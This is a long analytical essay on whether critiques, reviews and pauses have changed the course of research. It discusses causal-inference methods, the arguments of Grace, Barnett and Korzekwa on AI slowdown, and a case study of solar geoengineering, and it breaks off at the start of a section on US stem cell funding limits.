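# Have ethical critiques and research pauses changed the course of AI and biology?

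## What it means for a critique or a pause to redirect research

Scientists, governments and outside critics have long tried to steer research by objecting to it, reviewing it or asking researchers to pause it. Many of the best-known attempts concern biology and artificial intelligence. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and critics have objected for more than a decade to such research when it makes pathogens more dangerous. In 2023 the signatories of an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. This was an example of safety advocacy, which tries to change AI development because of the harm that advanced systems might do. The signatories wanted to slow capability research,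 which aims to make AI systems able to do more rather than safer.

It is hard to establish whether critiques and pauses change what scientists go on to do. Suppose a field loses half its funding within five years of being attacked by critics. Later writers will tend to credit or blame the critics because the funding fell after the attack. But the field's main method may have already stopped producing results. In that case, its funders would have left anyway, and the critics only said publicly what people inside the field had been saying privately.

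### Trajectories, pressures and outcomes

A research trajectory is the direction a line of research takes over time, as seen in its funding, people, publications, methods and products. Each of these gives a partial view. Grant records show early where a funder wants a field to go, but they leave out private money. Papers come later. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) put the time between a project's start and its publication at six months to a year in the field they studied. Patents show what someone hoped to sell. Counts of doctoral students and of scientists changing jobs can reveal a decline before papers do, because a laboratory keeps publishing for a while after its last recruit has left. Products matter most as evidence when a company does the research but publishes little.

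Furman and colleagues pick a set of founding papers and count the later papers that cite them, rather than searching for keywords, reasoning that anyone who builds on a discovery will normally cite it. They concede that citations are noisy, and two of the weaknesses they name apply directly to contested research. The count misses scientists who switch to a wholly new method, even though they may be pursuing the same goal. It can also make a field appear to shrink when scientists are still working in it but have stopped citing a controversial paper to avoid a funder's attention.

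The pressures on a field differ in who applies them and how binding they are. A critique argues that some work is dangerous, wrong or worthless, and it binds nobody. An expert review comes from a panel appointed by a funder or government, which may take the panel's advice or shelve it. In a voluntary pause, researchers or companies agree to stop certain work temporarily, though no law requires it. Under a funding restriction, a funder refuses to pay for certain work, which remains legal with other money. A legal ban applies regardless of who funds the work, but only within the lawmaker's jurisdiction. In practice, one of these can lead to another. A critique may prompt a review that recommends a restriction, and a historian then has to decide which of them mattered. Legal force is also a poor predictor of effect. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that people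 delayed or left unbuilt, Matthijs Maas mentions that English inventors and investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

If laboratories were breeding a mould to make a painkiller and critics feared that it would escape, the criticism could have several outcomes. The work might stop, with every group in the world destroying its cultures and nobody starting again. It might be delayed, with the groups waiting four years for sealed tanks and then carrying on as planned. Displacement means that the restricted work continues in another country, company or laboratory, or with another funder, as when a Danish team closes and its members rebuild the same tanks in Singapore. Substitution means that researchers pursue the same goal by a different method that avoids the objection or the rule, such as getting the painkiller from yeast.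 The field might also be renamed, so that grant applications call the same work "fungal manufacturing". Or the trajectory might stay unchanged, with the laboratories breeding as much mould as they would have without the criticism.

The number of Danish papers with "mould" in the title could fall, at least for a time, in five of those six cases. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a restriction most when the field is exciting, other funding is available and they disagree with the reason for the restriction, conditions that hold in much contested research.

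### The missing comparison

Saying that a critique, review or pause changed a field's trajectory means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Economists define the effect as the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it, for the same field in the same year. Abadie (2020) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls* that the outcome with the intervention can be observed. The difficulty lies in estimating the counterfactual outcome, because it can never be observed.

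The most troublesome rival explanation in this subject is the coincident dead end, a technical failure that arrives at about the same time as a critique and could explain the decline by itself. If the mould's yield stopped rising the year before the critics spoke, funders already had reason to leave. Both explanations can be true, since funders facing poor results may well cut sooner and deeper when a respected critic makes the cuts easier to justify. The political scientist David Collier treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), but in a 2019 addendum he took up a broader scheme by Sherry Zaks that also allows more than one rival to be true.

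It is also possible to overlook cases where concern about risk did stop a technology. When a state gives up a promising technology for this reason, Maas argues, later observers often conclude that "the technology probably was never viable". People remember weapons that were built better than proposals that were dropped, and some of those proposals left no public record, so any list of cases of restraint is probably too short. Maas seems right about this bias, but his own list shows how hard it is to correct for. It includes electric cars, which held an equal share of the US market in the 1900s and then declined. He attributes the decline to drivers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanting to go touring, but weak batteries could also have caused it.

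Voluntary pauses also have a selection problem, because researchers agree most readily to pause work they lose little by giving up. Suppose ten laboratories sign a one-year pause and all keep it. If eight had already planned to drop the experiments, the pause has stopped work at only two. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the same point about treaties. States mostly keep the treaties they sign, with little enforcement, and other scholars had inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues largely accept the compliance record but reject the inference, because states often draft treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

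Selection can also hide a real effect, because critics rarely target declining fields and usually choose fast-growing ones. If a pause halves such a field's growth, the field may still grow as quickly as its neighbours, and a careless comparison will then show no effect.

### Comparing a restricted field with a free one

Difference-in-differences estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and call it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today. Furman and colleagues applied the method to US limits on federal money for embryonic stem cell research.

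The arithmetic is short. Say a restricted field grows from 100 papers a year to 150, while a similar field that nobody restricted grows from 100 to 200. Anyone looking at the restricted field alone would report growth of 50% and might well call the restriction harmless. But the free field grew by 100 papers, so the restricted field should have reached 200 as well. It is 50 papers short, or 25% below expectation:

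(150 − 100) − (200 − 100) = −50

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the restriction both fields would have grown by the same amount on average. The fields can still differ in size and other fixed ways. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns growth that did not happen. If the restricted field had run into a dead end and would have reached 150 anyway, the figures would look the same even though the restriction had no effect.

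*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) reviews how the assumption can fail. Analysts usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand, but these tests often have too little statistical power to detect a real divergence, and five noisy annual totals for two fields are very little data. When the groups differ in size, the result also depends on whether analysts compare amounts or percentages. If the free field had grown from 200 papers to 400, assuming equal growth in papers would predict 300 for the restricted field, while assuming equal percentage growth would predict 200. The same data would then show a shortfall of either 150 papers or 50.

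The estimate also requires that nobody reacts early. Scientists who expect a rule may drop projects before it takes effect, so the "before" figure already includes part of the damage. The restriction also must not affect the comparison field, a condition that is hard to meet when displacement and substitution are among the likely outcomes. Suppose both fields would have reached 175 papers, but the restriction drove scientists who write 25 papers a year from one to the other. The totals are again 150 and 200, so the calculation gives a loss of 50 papers when the restricted field has lost only 25.

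Pauses pose an additional difficulty because their effects can outlast them. A laboratory that dismissed its technicians during a pause does not get them back on the day the pause lifts. Simple methods for studying an intervention that switches on and off miss such effects because they assume that only its current state matters.

*Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) proves that when people choose a treatment using unobserved information, parallel trends holds for every way they could use it if and only if the average trend without treatment is unrelated to that information. Laboratories that join a pause because their directors have always been cautious do not bias the estimate if cautious and bold laboratories would have grown at the same pace without the pause. By contrast, the estimate is biased if laboratories join because they privately know their experiments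 are failing, since that knowledge predicts their decline. An analyst who assumes nothing about why laboratories joined must assume that every laboratory's output would have changed by the same amount without the pause, which is implausible.

The effects of restrictions from outside the field are easier to study if certain conditions are met. Furman and colleagues say the policy should be unexpected, and there should be a comparison field that looked similar beforehand and was unaffected by the policy. They recommend talking to scientists in both fields before choosing the comparison field. They warn that if scientific developments prompted the policy, nobody can tell whether the policy or those developments caused the later change.

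When no single field is similar enough to serve as a comparison, analysts can use the synthetic control method, which builds one from a weighted average of several. They choose weights that are never negative and add up to one, so that the average matches the affected case as closely as possible before the intervention. Abadie's running example is the effect of the 1990 reunification on West German income per head. A plain average of other rich countries did not track West Germany even before 1990, but a weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) came much closer. The estimated effect is the gap after 1990 between West Germany's actual income per head and this weighted average.

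Because the weights are few and visible, a reader who knows the countries can question them. If reunification drew demand and investment away from Austria, the weighted average of the comparison countries fell too, and the estimate understates the harm from reunification. In research, the estimated effect would more often be too large, because scientists who leave a restricted field move into neighboring fields and make them grow.

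The method has several limits. With only one affected case, an analyst cannot tell a small effect from ordinary fluctuations in the outcome. Cases that went through a similar intervention cannot serve as comparisons, which is a problem if a pause is worldwide. Anticipation is easier to handle, because the analyst can move the assumed start date back to before anyone could have reacted. The worst problem is extreme cases. If a field grows faster than every candidate for the blend, no average of the candidates will grow as fast, and Abadie advises against the standard method where no credible blend exists. A field that provokes calls for a pause is quite likely to be extreme in this way.

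### Documents and returns

Even a good estimate of a shortfall doesn't show how it came about. Process tracing tries to explain this by using documents to establish who decided what, when and why. One of Collier's examples also concerns restraint. Nina Tannenwald studied why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after the Second World War. She used official documents, memoirs and biographies to find out whether horror at the bombings had developed into a norm that policy makers accepted.

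Collier classifies evidence by what finding it, or failing to find it, implies about a hypothesis. In the mould example, the hypothesis is that the field lost its grants because of critics. A run of hostile newspaper articles is a "straw in the wind", which makes the hypothesis a little more plausible but doesn't settle the question. A "hoop" test is one the hypothesis must pass to survive. If officials cut the grants before they had heard of the critique, the hypothesis is ruled out, but proof that they had heard of it establishes little. A minute showing that the committee rated the science as sound but refused the money because the mould might escape is a "smoking gun". Its absence would count only somewhat against the hypothesis, since committees do not minute everything. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, but Collier cautions that it is hard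 to eliminate an explanation conclusively in social science.

How much a document proves depends on what the reader already knows, so one historian may treat the minutes of a meeting as conclusive while another treats them as weak evidence. People also record the reasons that suit them. A director may cite ethical concerns when ending a programme that was failing, and a funder who gave in to protest may cite poor results. Companies rarely release their internal records. Even a complete record of one decision would not show how far the field would have gone without that decision.

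The return test checks whether work resumes once its technical obstacle is gone but the ethical objection remains. Suppose that twenty years later somebody breeds a mould with ten times the yield. It is no less likely to escape, and the critics still object. If laboratories take the work up again, poor yield had probably kept them away. If they leave it alone even though it would now be profitable, the objection is probably helping to deter them, or the rules and habits that grew out of it are.

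Either reading can be wrong. Objections usually change over twenty years as critics retire and the public gets used to the idea, and the new technique may be safer. A field may also fail to return because its experts have died or because yeast-based production took over the market. Even if a field does return, the critique may have delayed it by a decade. Nobody can run the test if the technical obstacle remains.

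## Three answers and what each predicts

People who study contested research give three broad answers to whether critics and pauses change it. Some think restraint works, and that enough disapproval from the right people can keep a valuable technology unbuilt for decades. Others think technique and money decide what people build, so critics can at best postpone it. A third group accepts that pressure has effects, but expects it mostly to change where scientists work, which methods they use and what they call the result. A single case can contain elements of all three, but the answers differ enough in what they predict to be tested against the record.

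### Restraint steers research

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) for people who feared advanced AI but thought trying to slow it was futile. Grace begins by pointing out that people pursue few of the technologies they could. Nobody builds machines that only hurt their owners, and Grace puts AI that would probably destroy its makers in the same class. Someone might build it by mistake, but there is no underlying economic incentive to do so.

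The next premise concerns technologies that would be profitable. Grace names about ten areas where safety or ethical concerns seem to have drastically slowed progress, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. According to Grace, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic forces also seem weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

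Grace's last premise is that restraint doesn't need a world treaty. People hold back together when they reach the same judgement separately, or when they fear what their peers will think. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of humans, for instance, and as far as Grace knows, they never made an agreement to avoid it. Grace concludes that slowing AI deserves serious thought and is, tentatively, a good idea.

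Most people who reject this argument say that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will win the race. Grace replies with a small model. Two players can each build a weapon at a cost of 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Whatever the rival does, building pays better, which makes this an ordinary arms race. Now add a probability p that building by either player destroys everything both of them own. A player who builds alone expects

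9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

and gets 0 if neither builds. If the rival is building anyway, joining in yields −1 − 10p, while abstaining yields −10. So a player should always build when the chance of ruin is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. In between, the best choice is to copy the rival. Grace works through the 50% case and stresses that the payoffs are invented.

The model undermines the idea that a rival's existence is enough to justify racing. Its support for restraint is weaker, because it assumes that both players agree on p. Suppose one company thinks the chance of ruin is 5% and another thinks it is 50%. The first company builds. The second then builds too, because it expects to lose 6 if it builds and 10 if it doesn't. Restraint in the middle range therefore depends on persuading the least worried player. A commenter on Grace's essay quoted a related objection by Rohin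 Shah, an AI safety researcher, that efforts to slow AI will probably constrain the companies that care about safety but not those that dismiss the danger.

Grace's list of slowed technologies is a set of guesses, some made with help from the language model GPT-3. AI Impacts then looked for firmer evidence in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. This excludes anyone who held back for their own safety or profit. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, investigated solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen others, from airships to fracking, that nobody there has investigated. Because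 the researchers looked specifically for restraint, the cases can show that it happens but not how often.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Heninger's colleague Korzekwa (2023) found that social norms accounted for much of the restraint in all three cases, especially where regulations backed them. A drug company that infected volunteers with covid in defiance of medical ethics would have risked its reputation and perhaps its survival. Regulators had little reason to loosen restrictions, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something beneficial. Restraint also reinforced itself. Korzekwa estimates that US safety rules raised the cost of building nuclear plants about tenfold, so utilities built fewer, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the plants stayed uncompetitive.

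It isn't clear that anybody was seriously tempted, which Korzekwa calls the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more from selling the same doses two months sooner. Much of the gain from nuclear power would have reached the public as cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. If the people who could build a technology stood to gain little from it, their restraint doesn't need an ethical explanation.

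Korzekwa notes that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and that drug companies spend billions a year on trials they would like to shorten. Governments also pay for public health without expecting a profit, so they have a reason to pursue a technology even if no company can capture its value. These points are a partial reply, stronger for vaccines and reactors than for geoengineering, where the gap between the value to the world and the value to any one actor is widest.

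### Solar geoengineering as a test

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The version researchers discuss most would spray fine particles into the stratosphere. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even the lowest benefit in that range is a hundred times the highest cost, but no country has tried it.

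The return depends heavily on who pays. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year beyond its existing climate policies, which is between 0.1% and 1% of the global benefit. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. An oil company would gain little, and its customers might punish it. Korzekwa therefore leaves open whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

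Those estimates also assume that the method works and does little harm. Heninger believes this, but many climate scientists don't accept it. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades of papers nobody can tell whether the world could ever use it responsibly. A government that doesn't know whether the benefit exists has a much weaker reason to pay for it. Korzekwa adds that the particles take effect within months or years and that warming is not yet very costly, so governments can wait. The lack of deployment is therefore poor evidence of restraint. The lack of research is harder to explain, because research is cheap and would settle whether the benefit is real.

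Heninger argues that opponents acted early enough to block everything that came later. Governments won't deploy the method without field data, field data require experiments, and experiments require a literature and funders who take the method seriously. For many years scientists kept the subject out of their journals. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist quoted in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan 2026), said it was taboo for a long time and that people typically saw it as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published an article that took the idea seriously. Korzekwa writes that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, and cites this as proof of how much one respected scientist can influence a small field.

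The source for that number supports a weaker claim. In *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014) found 16 papers on solar methods between 1990 and 2007 and 15 in 2008 alone, about 17 times the earlier yearly average. But at least one of the 16, a much-cited article by Tom Wigley, appeared in 2006, so the rise from the years just before 2008 was probably smaller. Heninger's figure of more than 50 papers a year by 2009 is harder to reconcile with these data. Oldham and colleagues counted 193 solar papers in total and 49 in 2013, which leaves at most 113 for 2009 to 2012, or about 28 a year.

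Papers on all kinds of climate engineering rose from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, and most of the new ones dealt with removing carbon dioxide from the air, which scientists were already discussing openly. Compared with carbon removal, part of the increase in solar papers looks like a general rise in interest that would have come without Crutzen. An earlier count by different researchers, who used broader searches, doesn't show the dip from 2004 to 2007 that makes the overall jump look so steep, though the papers it adds are mostly about oceans, soil and farming. Crutzen probably did help to end a taboo, since solar papers grew much faster than the field as a whole, but a factor of 20 is more than anyone can credit to his one article.

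In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what Oldham and colleagues call a de facto moratorium on climate engineering, but publications on solar methods still rose every year from 2010 to 2013.

Opponents had more success with outdoor experiments. A British project called SPICE planned to test a delivery system by pumping about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon, according to Scientific American's *Canceled*. The research council that funded the project postponed the test in September 2011, partly because the public had heard too little about it, and the team called it off in May 2012. Matthew Watson, who led the project, gave two reasons, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*: no international rules existed for such research, and two people on the project had applied for a patent on the hose system before the project began.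 Their colleagues learned of the application about a year in and worried that someone would exploit the patent for profit. Watson's personal statement, which a reader reposted in *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012), adds that all the partners agreed to stop.

Neither reason is a technical failure, so the rival explanation, that the work happened to reach a technical dead end at the same time, does not apply. But a conflict of interest inside the team is a different cause from a campaign outside it, and no document shows conclusively which mattered more. The research itself continued. Banks (2012), in *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, reported that SPICE would go on with laboratory experiments and computer simulations.

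Harvard's SCoPEx project offers a clearer link between protest and outcome. David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release small amounts of particles in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. Kahn and Levien (2021), in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, reported that the researchers postponed a flight after objections from an Indigenous peoples' group in Sweden. They suspended work in August 2023, and Keutsch gave up the experiment the following March. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of any field test to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents, and the campaigners at ETC Group (2024) claimed a victory. In Harvard's own announcement, *An Update on SCoPEx*, Shaw and Stock give no cause for the final decision and say that Harvard will go on studying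 solar geoengineering by other means. The protest clearly caused the 2021 postponement, and it is a good but unproven explanation for Keutsch's decision almost three years later.

Opponents kept two small experiments from happening, and as late as December 2024 solar geoengineering research consisted of modelling and a handful of small outdoor trials, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* puts worldwide funding at $214 million for 2021–2025, up from $19.1 million for 2011–2015, which is more than an eightfold increase after inflation. By the end of 2025, philanthropists had supplied 38% of all the money, governments 33% and commercial investors 29%. Nearly all the commercial money, $75 million, went to one company, Stardust Solutions. Funders have committed another $154 million from 2026 onwards.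 About a third of that comes from governments, almost all of it from Britain.

Attitudes toward climate intervention have changed too. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on the subject in Reykjavik, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant public debut for the field. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for it. Opponents are still active, and according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)*, a bloc of African governments began talks in late 2025 on an agreement to ban funding, experiments and patents.

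People who believe in restraint can point out that the field is still tiny. It received about $44 million a year in 2021–2025, when the world was investing up to $2 trillion a year in clean energy. People who credit incentives can answer that funders came once warming looked harder to stop, though the objections had changed little. Both readings fit, because the taboo weakened in the same years that the need grew. The case supports the view that a small group of scientists and campaigners can hold up a technology for a decade or more while it is young, publicly funded and not obviously profitable. Korzekwa doubts that such a taboo would work on AI, which already has a large literature, many careers and companies that expect to profit.

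### Technique and incentives decide

The oldest evidence against the power of critics comes from discoveries that two or more people made independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, published in 1922 by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton returned to the subject in 1961 in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. Merton argued that these figures understate the pattern, because scientists usually drop their work when they learn that a rival has published, and so many discoveries that look unique were ones that another scientist was also close to making.

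In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil use this record to argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. The three previously worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs.

Barnett and colleagues argue that each advance has to wait for others, as the telescope had to wait for lens grinding, and that invention follows fast once the prerequisites exist. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it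 in 2022. They see the same convergence in whole societies. The Aztecs had irrigation, currency, street grids and a professional army when the Spanish arrived, after more than 10,000 years without contact with Europe.

The remaining premise deals with apparent successes of restraint. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulators nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job for a similar price. They say the real test is a technology that nothing else can replace. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. Smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and US controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give any country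 an advantage, so one generation of abstinence proves little. Because AI promises large and immediate gains, they conclude that attempts to forgo it will fail.

Much of this is persuasive about the long run. But even if a technology would arrive eventually, it does not follow that its timing and form cannot be changed.

Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but not that pressure on all of them at once would achieve nothing, because Hall and Héroult were both free to work. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance every year of making some discovery, which is inevitable as long as at least one keeps working. Somebody will make it in about a year and a half on average. If one laboratory drops out, the average wait grows by only about five weeks, and Merton's cases illustrate this small effect of losing one inventor. But if a norm or rule halves every laboratory's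 chance, the average wait becomes two and a half years, and if nine of the ten stop, it becomes ten years.

Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out whatever nobody completed. If scientists in three countries abandoned a technology for the same ethical reason, it would not appear among Merton's 264. The lists therefore show that completed discoveries often had several discoverers, but they can't show what share of possible discoveries people have put off.

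Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology. They present the real choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about, and they close by inviting software engineers to help accelerate it. Their invitation assumes that effort changes when automation arrives. If adding engineers can bring full automation forward, then removing them, or the chips and money they use, can push it back, even if competitors make up part of the difference. Grace calls it a bad habit to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so that a delay that can't last forever counts as no delay. If someone needs five more years to make a system safe, a five-year delay gives them enough time.

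The form of a technology is even less settled than its date. Barnett and colleagues mention that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia and on papyrus in Egypt, and they treat such differences as minor. Some are, but the choice between gas and electric refrigerators affected every household. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* reports that refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers decades ago. Electric refrigerators were not inevitable, even if refrigeration may have been. In contested research, critics often object to the form a technology takes.

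Someone who thinks incentives decide the outcome can answer that the exact dates don't matter, and that the examples still suggest restraint fails once a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. This is the best version of the view, and its prediction is clear, but it needs a deadline. Without one, every technology that people have held back for thirty years counts as merely late. It also needs a way to recognise a good substitute in advance. Barnett and colleagues treat coal and gas as near-equivalents of nuclear power, while AI Impacts estimates that forgoing nuclear power has led to billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year in some countries. If voters will accept losses of that size, restraint can survive without a cheap alternative.

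Geoengineering gives this view some support. Oldham and colleagues found only 28 families of patent filings on solar methods up to 2013, which is consistent with few people expecting to make money in the field. Commercial investors came in once there was a business plan. Young (2026) reported in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company wants governments as its customers. Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue the technology for a strategic edge. The work grew when the expected gains became easier to capture, although nobody had answered the ethical objections.

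### Pressure moves research or changes its form

Scientists rarely respond to pressure by dropping a question they care about. An economic model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein helps to explain why. In *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008) they assume that scientists value control over their work and will accept lower pay to keep it. A useful product takes several steps. At each step a scientist who follows the commercially useful approach has a probability p of success, and success is worth V. A university lets scientists follow some other approach if they prefer it. A company can insist on the useful one, but it has to pay extra, z, to make up for the lost freedom. Where scientist and company disagree, taking control pays when

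pV > z

Early in a line of research, V is small because many uncertain steps still separate the idea from a product. At that stage, universities can do the work more cheaply than companies. V rises as the product gets closer, and at some point companies take over.

Aghion and colleagues' model has implications for ethical critics, although they were not writing about ethics. Scientists accept lower pay in exchange for control over their work, so a funder that forbids certain experiments gives them a reason to look for another funder. The model also implies that campaigners can influence a university while V is small, but lose influence later, when a company can pay scientists enough to accept both its orders and the public's disapproval.

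Fiona Murray's *The Oncomouse That Roared* (2010) examines how scientists responded when a company tried to restrict them. Harvard researchers had engineered a mouse to develop cancer. The chemical company DuPont held the rights to Harvard's patent and wanted control over how other scientists shared the mice and a claim on what they discovered with them. Mouse geneticists stayed in the field, and few simply obeyed. They protested and kept exchanging mice while the US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms. Some later took out patents of their own and used them to protect academic sharing. The pressure was commercial, so the case is only an analogy for an ethical critique, but it shows scientists changing the rules they worked under so that they could continue the same work.

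The view that pressure relocates or reshapes research rests on two premises. The first is that researchers are more attached to a goal than to a particular method, employer or country. The second is that funders and governments disagree, so another will usually support work that one refuses. If both are true, a local restriction should reduce research locally and increase it elsewhere. US limits on embryonic stem cell funding are the best-measured example. Furman and colleagues found a shortfall in US papers that narrowed within a few years as scientists adapted.

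Warnings may also draw attention and money to the thing they warn about. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made this argument in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) and coined the word "criti-hype" for this kind of criticism. In Vinsel's account, critics often accept what promoters say a technology will do and dispute only whether that is good. For example, a company claims that its software can steer what people want, and a documentary repeats the claim as a threat. Both lead the audience to believe that the software is powerful, which is what the company wants them to believe. Worrying about imaginary powers also leaves critics less time for the ordinary harms of existing products.

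For AI, this means that a warning about machines able to overthrow humanity can sound to an investor like a description of a very valuable product. The founders of some leading AI laboratories gave the danger of advanced AI as a reason for starting them, which suggests that warnings can draw people into the field as well as deter them. Vinsel argued from examples and did not try to measure how much any warning had changed investment. Nuclear power fits this argument poorly, since decades of frightening claims about reactors coincided with tighter rules and fewer plants. Alarm probably attracts more investment when people fear the capability being sold, as with AI, than when they fear an accident.

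In geoengineering, there is better evidence that pressure changed the form of research than that it moved research elsewhere. SPICE carried on indoors, and Harvard expected to use the SCoPEx equipment for other work in the stratosphere. The climate economist Gernot Wagner was among the scientists who feared a worse outcome. In Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, he said that when responsible researchers hold back they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas". The growth of Stardust doesn't clearly confirm this fear. The company received its first $15 million in 2023, the year the SCoPEx team suspended work, but most of its funding came in 2025, and SRM360's figures show no money or staff passing from SCoPEx to Stardust. Investors may simply have seen an opportunity. It is also unclear how much room irresponsible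 actors have. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

This view's main weakness is that it can explain almost anything. A defender can say that the work moved somewhere nobody has looked if the number of papers falls, and that critics drew attention to it if the number rises. The defender can answer this objection by committing to numerical predictions. Suppose a restriction reduces one country's output by 50 papers a year. If the rest of the world publishes 50 more than it otherwise would have, the work has moved. If it publishes no more than expected, the restriction stopped the work. A gain of 20 would mean that 40% of the work moved and 60% stopped, which is probably closer to the usual case than either extreme. A gain of 70 would suggest that the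 dispute attracted newcomers.

Even complete displacement can matter. If the work moves from crowded city laboratories to a remote building with better seals, a critic who feared that an organism would escape has achieved something, though a critic who thinks nobody should make the organism has not. Moving also takes time and money. Scientists must find new funders, learn another method or emigrate, and those who can are usually the ones with the strongest reputations and the best contacts.

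### What each answer predicts

No single measure can distinguish the three answers. For example, work that reappears under another funder could have moved because of pressure or because the new funder pays better. Cases are most informative when several measures agree, or when a stalled method has revived and the return test applies. The predictions below describe each answer in its pure form.

| What to measure | Restraint steers research | Technique and incentives decide | Pressure moves research or changes its form |
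|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | Falls worldwide, relative to similar fields that critics left alone | Follows results and expected profit, with no further drop because of the critique | Stays about the same worldwide, or rises if warnings attract money |
| Location | Declines in many countries, including some without a formal rule | Follows skills and money, with no shift when critics speak | Declines where pressure is strongest and grows elsewhere by a similar amount |
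| Method | Researchers give up the contested method even where it works best | Researchers use whatever works best and switch when a better technique appears | Researchers switch to a method or label that avoids the objection, even at a higher cost |
| Timing | Decline begins after the critique or rule and lasts as long as the disapproval | Decline begins when results stall, often before the critique, and any delay from pressure is short | A dip follows the pressure, then a recovery as researchers adapt |
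| Behaviour once technical obstacles fall | Work stays rare while the objection stands | Work resumes quickly despite the objection | Work resumes first in countries, companies or forms that the critics cannot easily reach |

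## Whether restrictions stop work or move it: US limits on embryonic stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can multiply indefinitely and turn into nearly any tissue in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human ones in 1998, and scientists hoped to use them to replace cells that patients lose to Parkinson's disease, diabetes or a heart attack. At the time, researchers had to destroy an embryo about a week old to start a cell line, a self-renewing stock that laboratories can share. From 2001 to 2009 the US government limited its funding for this work. The limits came as a surprise and applied to one young field but not to similar ones, so economists have been able to study their effects more closely than those of most restrictions.

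### What the policy paid for

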